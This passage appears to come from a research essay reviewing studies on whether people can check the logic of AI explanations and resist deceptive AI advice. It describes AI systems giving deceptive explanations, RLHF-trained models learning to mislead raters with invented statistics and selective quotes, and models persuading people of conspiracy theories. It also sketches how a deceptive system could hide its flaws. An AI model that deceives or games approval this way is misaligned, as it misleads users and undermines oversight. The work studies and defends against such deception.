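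Recent studies of written explanations also suggest that reading an AI's reasons does not necessarily help people reject its bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the researchers expected explanations in ordinary language to let people assess the logic behind AI advice. People followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases with an explanation and 69.9% without (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement one would expect if people had used the explanations to catch mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations increased agreement whether or not the AI was right.

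*Critical or Compliant?* comes closer to measuring judgement, because it looked at whether people noticed errors in a model's reasoning steps. Those who agreed with the model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. This could mean that agreement makes people careless, or that people who miss an error have no reason to disagree. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Invalid explanations often have this flaw, since the step from the reasons to the verdict is missing and no sentence looks wrong.

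Other studies have measured how people read AI responses. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 81 seconds on a language model's response before opening the questions about it. When the model had first asked them to clarify their request, they spent 55 seconds, and in that group reading time did not differ significantly between flawed and correct responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked gaze and mouse movements. People quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but spent more of their time on the early part of long ones. A gap in the argument near the end of a long explanation may therefore get less attention. This probably mattered little for GPT-3's explanations of headlines, which were short.

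Self-reports are less informative. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they sometimes or often reviewed a model's reasoning steps, but the researchers had chosen all nine for their experience, and many products hide these steps.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Outcome it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | Answers to a later question on the same fact | Reading, indirectly |
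| *Is That Clear?* | Seconds spent on a response | Reading |
| Springer and Whittaker, interviews | Comments while using the system | Reading |
| Chen and colleagues | Comments on explanations, and answers with and without AI | Reading and changing one's answer |
| *Critical or Compliant?* | Whether people noticed errors in the reasoning | Judging the argument |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Acceptance of wrong exits | Final answer |
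| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Following right advice and overriding wrong advice | Final answer |
| Main experiment on headlines | Belief before and after feedback | Changing one's answer |

The main experiment cannot show whether participants who believed a false headline missed the gap in the AI's explanation, noticed the gap but deferred to the AI, or did not read the explanation at all.

Presentation affects how hard an explanation is to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than a model's raw reasoning. That may encourage people to read them, but a summary can also leave out the faulty step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested judgement directly, and people located the faulty step more accurately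 in interactive formats without taking significantly longer. Making an argument easier to check can therefore improve people's judgement of it.

Access to evidence may make an explanation easier to check in a way that a better layout cannot. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment on how people use evidence and AI output when deciding whether to rely on the AI's advice. The experiment compares explanations that relate the evidence to the verdict with explanations that relate it to the model's uncertainty about the verdict. The cost-benefit account predicts less over-reliance when readers can compare an explanation with its source instead of taking its premises on trust. But they could catch a false premise this way without considering whether the verdict follows from it.

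## Can questions, warnings or training make readers check the logic?

Danry and colleagues conclude from their experiment on headlines that people should learn logical reasoning, but they left testing such training to future research. Other researchers have tried to change how people read, for instance by turning explanations into questions, holding back the AI's answer, or warning people about misleading arguments. Several of these methods made people accept fewer errors. It is less certain that they improved people's judgment, because readers who distrust everything also accept fewer errors.

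### Explanations as questions

The most direct test involving logic is an earlier study from the same laboratory. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements were logically valid. They compared no feedback, an ordinary explanation from an AI system that was always right, and a question from the AI that contained the relevant information.

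Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, shows one of the items. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the reason given is that Britain eventually repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one British bill means other government actions would fail too. An ordinary explanation could say that the argument is invalid because one failed law proves little about the rest, while the question leaves the reader to draw that conclusion.

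Participants recognised flawed statements significantly more often with questions than with no feedback or with ordinary explanations. The advantage over explanations is more surprising because the explaining system was always right. Anyone who followed it would have made no mistakes, so some participants must have disagreed with correct explanations.

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for another item, the argument that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half of the participants who read this as a statement considered it logical. When the AI instead asked whether one aggressive player shows that anyone who plays will be aggressive, 70% spotted the hasty generalisation. If the other half of the first group also spotted the flaw, the question raised the success rate from 50% to 70%.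 But these figures come from a magazine's summary of a single item, so the average effect across items may have been quite different.

In both examples, the AI has done the hard part by finding the gap in the logic, and the reader only has to recognise it. A reader of the bus-tour explanation would probably answer correctly if asked whether a tour called "Abortion Without Apology" shows that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". But a system that could ask this would not need to call the headline true. The questions also direct attention to the inference and away from the premises. The question about equality, for example, does not mention that Britain never repealed the law.

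The same dependence on the AI can arise when a system checks the logic itself. In the master's thesis *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, which also covers the question method, Danry (2023) explores systems that help people identify flaws in reasoning and warns that people may rely on them too much.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

In the question study, readers improved on flawed statements, which can happen in two ways. Suppose readers accept 80% of valid arguments (the hit rate) and 60% of invalid ones (the false-alarm rate), and two training courses each reduce the false-alarm rate to 40%. The first course teaches readers to find gaps in an argument, while the second only makes them less willing to accept any argument.

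| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Discernment (d′) | Correct judgements if half of the arguments are valid | Correct judgements if 90% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 60% | 76% |
| After learning to find gaps | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 70% | 78% |
| After becoming more suspicious | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | 62% | 63% |

In a study that used only invalid arguments, checking the logic and being suspicious of every argument would look equally good. But general suspicion is of little use when half of the arguments are valid, and harmful when most are. It is still a sensible response to a source that usually argues badly. If only one argument in ten were valid, it would raise the share of correct judgements from 44% to 60%.

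The question study may have produced either kind of improvement. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project page that gives the sample as 210, reports greater accuracy for logically invalid statements but does not report the same for valid ones. Readers may take a question that begins "does it follow that" as a hint that it doesn't. The page also reports that people wanted more information before deciding, which could reflect careful thought or general doubt. Telling these apart would require knowing how often people still accepted valid statements when the AI asked about them.

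### Making people think first

An interface can hold back the AI's answer so that people have to give their own first. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them with simpler designs that explained the AI's recommendations, in an experiment on choosing healthier food. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance.

There was also a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they trusted and liked it, and Danry and colleagues note that people found cognitive forcing more demanding. A company that designs its product around user ratings might therefore remove the features that protect users best. People with a high need for cognition benefited most, so those who most needed a push to think may have gained the least.

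The over-reliance result does not show whether people became more discerning, because over-reliance corresponds to the false-alarm rate in the table, which falls after either course. People trusted the more effective designs less, which makes it more plausible that over-reliance fell partly because of general suspicion.

The headline experiment used a mild form of the same idea by asking participants for a rating before they saw the AI's verdict. Because every participant gave this first rating, the experiment cannot show whether doing so limited the damage. Even less demanding interventions may help, such as pausing for a few seconds to consider whether a news item is accurate, which *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* describes as promising.

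*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) can separate discernment from suspicion because participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts both with and without errors. The study counts missing an error as over-reliance and rejecting an error-free draft as under-reliance. Participants received the "Assumptions" prompt, the "WhatIf" prompt, both or neither. They judged the drafts most accurately with "Assumptions" alone, followed by both prompts, then no prompt, then "WhatIf" alone.

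So the kind of prompt may matter more than how much thinking it requires. Asking about assumptions could work well for arguments with a missing step. A reader who asks what the bus-tour explanation assumes may realise that it treats the tour and the event in the headline as the same thing, whereas asking "what if the tour were cancelled?" does not help. But not all the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant, and spotting an error in a draft is a broader task than judging an inference.

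General encouragement to reflect may not be enough to make people check an AI's logic. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI's right and wrong suggestions before and after the researchers added features to the interface. Reflective questions prompted people to question the AI's reasoning, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing how confident the AI was seems to have worked better, because although people relied on the AI more overall, their reliance matched its accuracy more closely.

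A trial of logic training could borrow its materials from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. Each participant answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its explanation, an expert's explanation or the probability it gave to each option. The researchers separately measured how often people agreed with its correct answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones. The study did not train anyone, but if a logic course increased recovery without reducing agreement, that would be good evidence of better judgement.

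### Warnings and inoculation

A warning is much easier to add than a new interface. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, warning people in advance reduces their later reliance on misinformation but does not eliminate it. In research on retracted information, specific warnings that explained how such information keeps influencing people worked better than general ones, such as a note that some of it had not been double-checked. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes is general. A more specific one might read, "The reasons below can be true without supporting the verdict."

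Inoculation adds a refutation to the warning. It is named after vaccination because people first see a weakened form of the misleading argument, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested this with false balance, which means giving equal space to two sides when nearly all experts support one of them.

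Their first experiment included 714 Americans. Four of the five groups read an invented news article in which some scientists argued that humans cause global warming and others denied it. Before the article, one group read the inoculation, an account of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Another read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. A third read both texts, and a fourth read neither. All participants estimated how many climate scientists agree and answered questions about trust, with a higher average score indicating more trust.

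| What participants read | Estimated agreement among climate scientists | Trust in climate scientists | Trust in scientists who reject the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.35 | 3.34 |
| Article | 63.5% | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Inoculation, then article | 70.0% | 3.28 | 3.20 |
| The 97% figure, then article | 86.1% | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Both texts, then article | 83.9% | 3.44 | 3.27 |

The article lowered the estimate by about five points, and the inoculation cancelled this effect. The groups that read the article with and without inoculation differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.03, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). Giving people the 97% figure raised the estimate much more, but they had just read the answer to the question, whereas the inoculation dealt with a different industry and subject.

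That transfer from tobacco to climate matters for AI explanations because a language model can generate an argument for a false verdict on any topic, and nobody can refute every such argument in advance. A lesson about the technique might still apply to a new topic.

The trust ratings suggest that the inoculation made people doubt the dissenting scientists in particular, not all scientists in the news. Compared with the group that read only the article, the inoculated group trusted the dissenting scientists 0.18 points less (p = 0.04 by the same calculation) and trusted climate scientists about as much. General suspicion should have lowered trust in both. However, the difference is small, and trust was only one of several outcomes.

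No group read the inoculation and then an article about a question on which scientists really are divided, so we can't tell whether people had learned to recognise false balance or now doubted any report with two sides. The standard deviation of the estimates was 28 points with the inoculation and 22 without, so it may also have helped some readers a great deal and put others off.

In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues used misinformation that cited "fake experts", people who seem qualified to dispute the climate consensus but rarely are. Without inoculation, this misinformation lowered acceptance of human-caused warming among supporters of free markets and raised it among people with little support for them. Inoculation, which explained the technique beforehand, neutralised the harmful effect. In the elaboration likelihood model, a fake expert is a peripheral cue. These results suggest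 that people can learn to resist a cue, which is easier to describe than a missing step in an argument.

The protection from inoculation can last. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which it still fully protected people against climate misinformation after a week. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also describes the effects as relatively stable, but mentions recent studies suggesting that protection from advance warnings and similar measures may fade.

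None of these experiments inoculated people against AI explanations. Researchers could show participants the bus-tour explanation, point out that its reason, even if true, would not establish the headline, and then test them on explanations of unrelated headlines. Half of those explanations should be valid, so that participants who reject everything do not appear to have learned logic.

### Practice, feedback and evidence

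*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that experience alone does not teach people which AI advice to reject. Participants had a series of conversations with an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. In the first experiment, they received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the helpful and unhelpful assistants gradually diverged. In the second, 144 psychology students received no feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically in any condition.

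Including a helpful assistant in the study made it possible to tell learning from growing suspicion. With feedback, people came to treat good and bad assistants differently instead of distrusting them all. However, they were learning which assistants to believe, which they could do without examining any arguments, so a deceptive explanation from a system with a good record could still fool them. Outside an experiment, people also seldom find out whether an AI's verdict on a headline was right.

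Regular discussion with a chatbot may even weaken people's own judgement. MIT Media Lab describes a study in which 67 people judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged them again, in three sessions over four weeks. Conner-Simons reports in *Your brain on AI* that participants were at first 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, they were 15% worse at identifying fake news without it than at the start, though about a quarter felt they had improved. Boredom with the repeated task could explain part of the decline, but the results show no sign that the discussions taught a lasting skill.

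The same doubt applies to the question study. Participants judged each statement with the AI's question in front of them, so their success does not show that they would ask a similar question themselves the next day.

Giving readers relevant evidence may be easier than teaching them to check logic. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work* describes experiments in which more than 1,000 people judged 22 news claims, some true and some false. Some participants also received relevant evidence from PolitiFact to reason with. When the evidence was clear and helpful, they became about six or seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones, an improvement that general suspicion would not produce. But the participants received facts from a fact-checking site, not lessons in logic, and a deceptive AI system would choose its own facts.

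### Misleading questions

In their paper on headlines, Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could also use their method of asking questions. They write that a system that asks questions becomes more closely involved in a person's thinking, which could make deception harder to notice, and that misleading questions could create false memories.

For example, a deceptive AI system could support the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline by asking, "If Planned Parenthood is sending a bus to Raleigh for a new campaign, wouldn't it have announced that?" The sensible answer is yes, but it concerns the bus tour, not the event in the headline. A reader who misses the switch may feel that they worked out the conclusion themselves. Trouche and colleagues found that people criticise an argument more when they think it is someone else's, so the question could make the reader less critical.

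Even a logically sound question can mislead. Suppose the AI asks whether Biden's presence in Poland in March means that he visited American troops there. The correct answer is no, but he did visit them, and the trip is good evidence that he did. A reader who then doubts the headline about the visit ends up further from the truth. A system could undermine true headlines by pointing out real gaps in the arguments for them and asking nothing about the arguments for false ones. Readers who answered every question correctly would still be misled, because the system had chosen which arguments they examined.

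Microsoft warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. If the measure is asking readers questions, the test should include questions that defend false claims and questions that cast doubt on true ones. Otherwise, it would measure how much an honest questioner helps people but not how easily a dishonest one could mislead them.

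## Does checking the logic help when a false explanation is valid?

Danry and colleagues conclude from their experiment that logical reasoning can protect people from deceptive explanations. The argument looks simple:

1. Readers can tell when an explanation's conclusion does not follow.
2. Deceptive explanations are often invalid.
3. Therefore, checking the logic protects readers from deceptive explanations.

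This argument depends on an unstated premise, that deceptive explanations are invalid more often than honest ones. Otherwise, readers who rejected invalid explanations would lose good advice as often as bad. Even with that premise, the conclusion covers only invalid explanations. A valid deceptive explanation has a false premise, so a reader who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong.

### How much an invalid argument tells the reader

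Readers are modestly good at spotting invalid arguments. In the research on syllogisms, a person with typical discernment and no bias would classify about 63% of arguments correctly.

The main experiment can't show how often deceptive explanations are invalid, because Danry and colleagues deliberately balanced the set. They labelled 14 of the 28 deceptive headline explanations invalid, and 14 of the 28 honest ones. A reader who agreed with every label and rejected every invalid explanation would therefore have rejected half of the honest explanations and half of the deceptive ones. The researchers do not report how often GPT-3's explanations were invalid before the set was balanced.

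Suppose that an AI system is wrong about 20% of headlines, and that 60% of its deceptive explanations are invalid, compared with 30% of its honest ones. A reader who judges validity perfectly and finds an invalid explanation should raise the probability that the verdict is wrong from 20% to 33%. The verdict is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. A reader who classifies only 63% of arguments correctly should raise it only to about 23%, because many of the explanations they judge invalid are valid.

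### Repairing the bus-tour argument

Anyone who wants to deceive careful readers can also close the gap in the logic. The bus-tour explanation has a gap because its reason could be true and the headline still false, as would happen if Planned Parenthood had announced the tour in May but never used the name "Abort-a-Palooza".

Adding the premise "If Planned Parenthood announced this tour, then it announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2" makes the argument valid. An announcement in May is no longer a counterexample, because it would make the new premise false.

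The same repair makes any argument valid, because the reasons E and the added premise "if E, then V" together imply the verdict V. But it can't make a false verdict true. As logicians use "if", the added premise is false only when E is true and V is false. So when the verdict is false, the false premise is the added one if the tour was real, and the original reason if GPT-3 invented the tour.

| Version of the explanation | Does the headline follow? | Where the error is |
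|---|---|---|
| Planned Parenthood announced a bus tour for "Abortion Without Apology". | No | In the step to the headline, and in the premise if there was no tour |
| The same, plus "If it announced this tour, it announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2." | Yes | In one of the two premises |
| "On April 2, Planned Parenthood announced a bus tour called 'Abort-a-Palooza'." | Yes | In the premise |

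Few people would write the version in the middle row, because it draws attention to the weak point. The version in the last row is just as valid and reads like ordinary news. A language model can write it as easily as the original. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* makes the related point that people who spread misinformation may struggle with consistency and logical argument, while language models can produce persuasive false narratives with minimal effort. If many readers learned to reject arguments with gaps, a propagandist could ask the model for arguments without them. In the main experiment, false headlines shown with deceptive explanations labelled valid already averaged at least 2.58, although most of those labels are doubtful.

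Sometimes the reader repairs the argument without noticing, by assuming that the tour is the event in the headline. They are right that the argument in their mind is valid, but they are mistaken about a fact. A course that only taught them to recognise valid arguments would not correct this mistake. Writing out the missing conditional might correct it, because "if it announced this tour, it announced Abort-a-Palooza" looks much less obvious on the page than it feels while reading.

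### True premises and a false verdict

An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. Suppose an AI system supports the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline by writing, truthfully, that Planned Parenthood was running a campaign that spring with a provocative name and public events. The system omits a fact that GPT-3 gave in its honest explanation, which is that, according to Planned Parenthood, the organisation had said nothing about an "Abort-a-Palooza".

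In principle, a strict check of the logic always catches an argument with true premises and a false conclusion, because such an argument is invalid by definition. Danry and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they warn that deceptive explanations can connect "correct facts in misleading ways". But the strict check also rejects most honest arguments from evidence, such as inferring from Biden's presence in Poland that he visited American troops there. To tell honest arguments from deceptive ones, a reader has to know what the writer left out, which the text does not show.

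*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model persuades when it has to rely mainly on true claims. In each experiment, Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows three of the experiments, all with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

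| Version of GPT-4o | Claims for the theory that were false | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but barely changed its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory, or started to but ended up arguing against it. In conversations where it argued for the theory as asked, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

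Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. Their evidence for paltering is good but not conclusive, because about 6% of the claims were still false and may have contributed to the persuasion. In the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as overall. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and they did not randomly assign people to accurate conversations.

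A writer can slant true statements through presentation as well as selection. *JANUS* (2026), an evaluation of how language models distort facts when they have a goal, cites older research in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed how important people thought the information was. A reader could check every premise and inference and still misjudge how important the information is.

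### Do current models get the facts or the logic wrong?

Models' arguments for false answers usually include a false statement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* has the clearest figures. The researchers assigned GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 the answers to questions about science, logic and probability, then had another model classify what the two models wrote.

| | Model argued for a false answer | Model argued for a true answer |
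|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a false statement | 94% | 7% |
| Conversations with a misleading statement | 68% | 5% |

The model made a false statement in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer, so faulty logic alone can account for at most about 6% of them. Only 1.4% of all the conversations, including those with human persuaders, contained misleading statements but no false ones. So paltering, or misleading people without saying anything false, seems to be rare when models are free to lie. But two of the researchers often disagreed about which statements were misleading (κ = 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so that classification is unreliable.

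These numbers don't show that the logic was otherwise good, because a conversation can contain both a false statement and a gap in its logic. The false statement may also have little to do with the conclusion. Some arguments for true answers contained this kind of harmless error. When asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, the model repeatedly gave Mount Everest's scaled height as about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. So finding a false premise doesn't show that a verdict is wrong, and neither does finding a gap.

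How often a model makes false claims also depends on the model. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four models to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time, Grok 4 82.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 40.7% and GPT-5.2 3.6%. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. With the other three, belief rose by 16 to 23 points. Claude raised it the most, although its rate of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, so a higher rate evidently did not make a model more convincing.

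All of these models were told to persuade. A model that makes an honest mistake may fail differently, and the evidence on how it fails depends on the task. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026), experts sorted 150 wrong answers from each of several models by main cause. The questions were about teaching. Gaps in subject knowledge were the largest single category for every model, at 32% to 40%. For the most capable model, another 52% of the errors concerned teaching itself, such as misjudging what a learner had understood. That leaves at most 16% for contextual reasoning errors, although some of the teaching errors probably involved bad reasoning too.

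Results differ on logic puzzles because the puzzles supply all the facts. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested models on difficult puzzles in Chinese, and between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from missing cases that the rules allowed or adding cases that they did not. Most models missed cases far more often than they added them. The bus-tour argument has a similar flaw, and is invalid because it overlooks the possibility that the tour and the event in the headline are different things. So recent models still make logical mistakes, but on hard puzzles a reader would have to work through the same cases to notice them.

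None of these studies sorted explanations of false headlines by whether the conclusion followed and whether the premises were true. False premises are clearly common in model-written text meant to persuade. Deceptive explanations may also often be invalid, but the evidence for that comes mostly from GPT-3.

### Many claims, some of them false

Models also make more claims than a reader can check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, then checked the models' 466,769 factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. The models were most persuasive when they made many claims, but they were also less accurate in those conversations.

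| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models apparently make more mistakes when they try to supply more facts, and people respond to the number of facts.

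*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a later series of experiments comparing newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 such claims, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

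Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying or inventing things when more of the claims were wrong (r = 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These conversations were about policies, such as whether the government should do something, so the models were not defending false verdicts. The results are still relevant to valid deceptive explanations, because people can reject one only by doubting a premise. If they can't tell which claims are false, they will accept the premises and reason correctly to the false conclusion.

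### Training models to win approval

Developers can make this problem worse without meaning to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading tasks and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right.

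The training made people approve the model's answers more often but hardly made the answers more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers. The researchers trained the question-answering model on either ratings of similar arguments or general ratings of chatbot answers, and also tested a model that wrote computer programs.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
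|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before the model was trained for approval, some of its arguments for wrong answers were easy to reject by their logic. One defended answer A at the start and answer B at the end. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, and their remaining fallacies were subtler. The model also supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selectively chosen passages from the text. So the training removed some of the flaws that a logic check can find but left the false and selective premises. These observations come from reading examples, not counting them, and the models were small even for 2024.

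Larger models have since shown a similar trade-off. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. The newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers can't tell which part of OpenAI's training was responsible. When they trained their own system to select the most persuasive of several replies, accuracy also fell, but only by about 2 points.

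Whether false explanations mislead people depends on what developers reward. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were correct instead of on approval, the wrong answers misled people far less often. GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that a capable model doesn't have to argue for whatever its user asks. Rewarding correct answers or having models refuse such requests would protect readers who never check the logic.

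### Finding the premise that carries the verdict

A defender of logic checks could reply that they are still useful when an explanation is valid, because they show which premises to look up. Suppose an AI system writes that Planned Parenthood is launching a bus tour, that the tour will stop in Raleigh, that it belongs to a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology" and that the organisation announced it on April 2 as "Abort-a-Palooza". A reader can cross out each claim in turn and ask whether the headline still follows. The headline still follows without the stop in Raleigh or the name of the campaign, but not without the last claim, so that is the one to check.

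This reply is right, but in this example the reader gains little. The last claim is almost the same as the headline, so they could have ignored the explanation and searched for the headline. The method saves more work when the crucial premise is easier to check than the verdict. For example, the imagined assistant that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production might make its argument valid by adding that freeze-drying vaccines releases more greenhouse gas than all other human activities combined. Someone who could not research the causes of climate change could still look up whether that is true.

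Crossing out claims also works poorly when an argument rests on many small pieces of evidence. If a model gives 37 reasons for a conclusion and each adds a little support, removing any one of them barely weakens the argument, so the reader doesn't get a short list of claims to look up.

There is little evidence that readers use logic this way. In the conversations with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and human persuaders, about half of the participants asked probing questions and 31% openly disagreed, but the persuader could answer their questions with another false claim. Participants who said on a questionnaire that they enjoyed thinking were best at resisting persuasion. The researchers had told participants not to use outside sources, so the experiments could not show whether they would have looked anything up.

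The participants in Wen and colleagues' study could check the source passage on the screen. It was too long to read in three minutes, and a correct judgement earned them $3 instead of $1.50, so they had good reason to look for the few sentences that mattered. They used all of their time and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after its training. Looking up a premise does not help much when the model has quoted a real sentence and left out the one that contradicts it. However, nobody had taught the participants to search for the premises the conclusion depended on, so the study doesn't show that such teaching would fail.

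The evidence is more encouraging for people who know which premises are false. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, after promoting a conspiracy theory, the model told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Some of that fall may be due to the admission rather than the rebuttals. The model also identified the false claims for participants, whereas readers of a valid deceptive explanation would have to find them on their own.
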